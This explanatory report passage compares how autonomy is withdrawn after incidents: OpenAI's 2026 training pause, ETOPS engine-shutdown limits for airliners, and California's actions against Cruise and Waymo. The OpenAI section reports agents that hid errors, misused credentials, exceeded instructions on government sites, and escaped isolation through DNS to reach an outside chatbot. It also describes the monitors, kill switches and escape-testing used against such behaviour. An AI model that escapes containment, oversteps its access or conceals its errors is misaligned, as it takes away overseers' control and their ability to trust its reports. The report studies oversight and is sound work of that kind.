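In September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, unreleased models had concealed errors, misused credentials and moved files online.

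#### The September pause

On September 20, an agent doing a training task that involved search found a gap in its isolation and used DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed, which may explain the delay.

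OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents, in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

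Before resuming, OpenAI blocked the escape route at two independent layers. It also decided not to restart the training run in which the escape happened, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The training had already penalised this kind of escape, so OpenAI planned a new run with more measures to keep the model to its task. ChatGPT and the public API kept running throughout.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the longer-term arrangements, which divide a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Models train without internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the research environment so that staff can find weaknesses in it. A central control system can stop a research job's output within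 35 seconds of an order.

#### Which parts of a demotion rule were present

OpenAI had some elements of a demotion rule. Its time limit for stopping a suspicious activity dated from August. It restricted research rather than every use of its models, and it fixed the known cause before resuming. The November document adds a promotion gate between stages.

But OpenAI did not publish a threshold for pausing all frontier training, or the amount of trouble-free work that would end such a pause. Its condition for resuming in September was its own confidence, which outsiders cannot check against a number. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, moved towards a clearer standard by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

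OpenAI was also the main judge of its own case. An internal advisory group can examine its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce came in mid-November, six weeks after training resumed, with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The published incidents do not provide an error rate, because OpenAI did not say how many comparable runs had gone well. According to 北京商报, Anthropic said it had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs of its own models and found three escapes, or about one in 47,000. This rate may understate the risk, because the escapes happened where someone had set up the isolation wrongly. If the isolation worked in most of the other runs, those runs provide little evidence of what the models would have done with a way out.

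A rise in incidents could also result from closer monitoring alone, since OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July. Some misbehaviour may still escape notice because the monitoring relies partly on the models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual goals.

### Engine shutdowns on twin-engine airliners

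US rules normally keep twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of a suitable airport, in case an engine fails. An exception called ETOPS lets airlines fly further away if they show that the aircraft and its engines are reliable enough, according to a notice on GovInfo, the US government's publications site.

Regulators count in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over the past 12 months across the world fleet for each combination of aircraft and engine. ARSA (2024), an association of aircraft repair companies, and the website CustomsMobile reproduce the limits in the table. The last column gives the separate rates at which an individual airline must investigate its own fleet.

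| Maximum flying time from an airport | World-fleet limit per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's own rate that requires a review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, falling to 0.02 once airlines have made required changes | Above 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | Above 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | Above 0.02 |

A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours means one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours. The FAA's *Appendix K* normally requires at least 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world fleet to show that a new combination is reliable enough. Five shutdowns in that time would match the 0.02 limit, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.006 to 0.047, so monitoring needs to continue after approval. CustomsMobile's *Appendix P to Part 121* requires airlines to keep tracking engine reliability.

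If an airline's rate exceeds the level in the last column, it must carry out a comprehensive review to look for common causes and systemic errors, and report its findings and any corrective action to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 30 days. Exceeding the rate does not automatically end the airline's approval.

This makes sense because even a large airline has few shutdowns to count. Suppose an airline with 180-minute approval has 20 twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 160,000 engine-hours. If its engines' true shutdown rate is 0.02, it has about a 22% chance of five or more shutdowns in a year, which would put it above 0.03. At a true rate of 0.01, the chance is only about 2%. With this many false alarms, a review is reasonable, but an automatic ban would ground many airlines because of bad luck.

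The review looks for common causes because the main danger is losing both engines. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the remaining engine has only about a 1 in 17,000 chance of shutting down during a three-hour diversion, if failures are independent. The risk is much higher if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both engines. The Federal Register rule *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) therefore limits "dual maintenance", such as doing the same work on both engines during one visit.

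Regulators can also act on a specific fault without waiting for the fleet average to rise. A training course from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, lists special evaluations of individual events alongside the monitoring of fleet averages and trends. In April 2018, the FAA cut the limit from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines, after compressor blades had failed. If one engine shut down, the other would have to work harder for the rest of the flight, which could make its own blades fail. The aircraft kept flying under the lower limit but had to stay closer to airports, which reduced the time one engine might have to carry the extra load.

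### Permits and recalls for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars and can restrict or suspend them. In August 2023, it told the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its fleet after a crash with a fire engine. That October, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never resumed its driverless service in California, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

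The DMV's action against Waymo in 2026 was narrower. On May 18, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Restrictions and corrective actions followed, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Such a recall usually means a software update, and the cars can stay on the road.

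In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another appeared to try to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways within days, on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had to stop freeway rides in California, and the company also stopped them in its other markets.

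Waymo then filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the filing lists 11 entries into closed lanes and includes no final remedy, so the cars remain off freeways. The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed the update for it.

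Federal investigators are also examining whether an earlier repair worked. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the known violations happened after the company said the fix was in place. The update did not solve the problem, though it may have reduced the rate of violations if the fleet grew or people began reporting them more often. Two federal agencies are separately investigating a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

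#### A good average and a specific weakness

In a study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, Waymo's researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers even on freeways, the freeway ban may lead to more injuries by moving passengers into ordinary cars. But an average over all driving is weak evidence of how the cars behave in freeway construction zones, where a mistake could kill workers. The DMV had also already tried milder restrictions in May, and the ban leaves Waymo's service on city streets intact.

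A ban limited to construction zones would have been narrower still, but it would have depended on the cars recognising those zones, which they had failed to do. Similarly, an invoice company cannot rely on its agent to send unusual invoices to a reviewer if the agent fails to notice that they are unusual.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

| Case | What counted against the system | Who judged | How fast autonomy fell | What restores it |
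|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Whatever the user noticed | The user | At once, if the user interrupts | The user's choice |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | One escape from isolation | OpenAI | The job stopped after 2.5 hours | New safeguards and OpenAI's confidence in them |
| ETOPS | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, plus serious individual faults | Airlines and the FAA | No automatic cut when an airline exceeds its rate | For a specific fault, a repair the FAA accepts |
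| Waymo on freeways | Repeated entries into construction zones | California DMV | Within days of the November incidents | Proof to the DMV of effective corrective action |

Of these cases, only ETOPS has published numerical limits. These limits are possible because airlines record both engine-hours and shutdowns, and a shutdown is easy to recognise. Setting a similar limit for Waymo would require counting the closed lanes its cars had approached as well as the 11 they entered.

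Both regulators also acted on warning signs instead of waiting for a disaster. Almost every engine shutdown ends in a safe landing, and nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, but such events happen often enough to reveal a problem before a rarer, fatal accident occurs.
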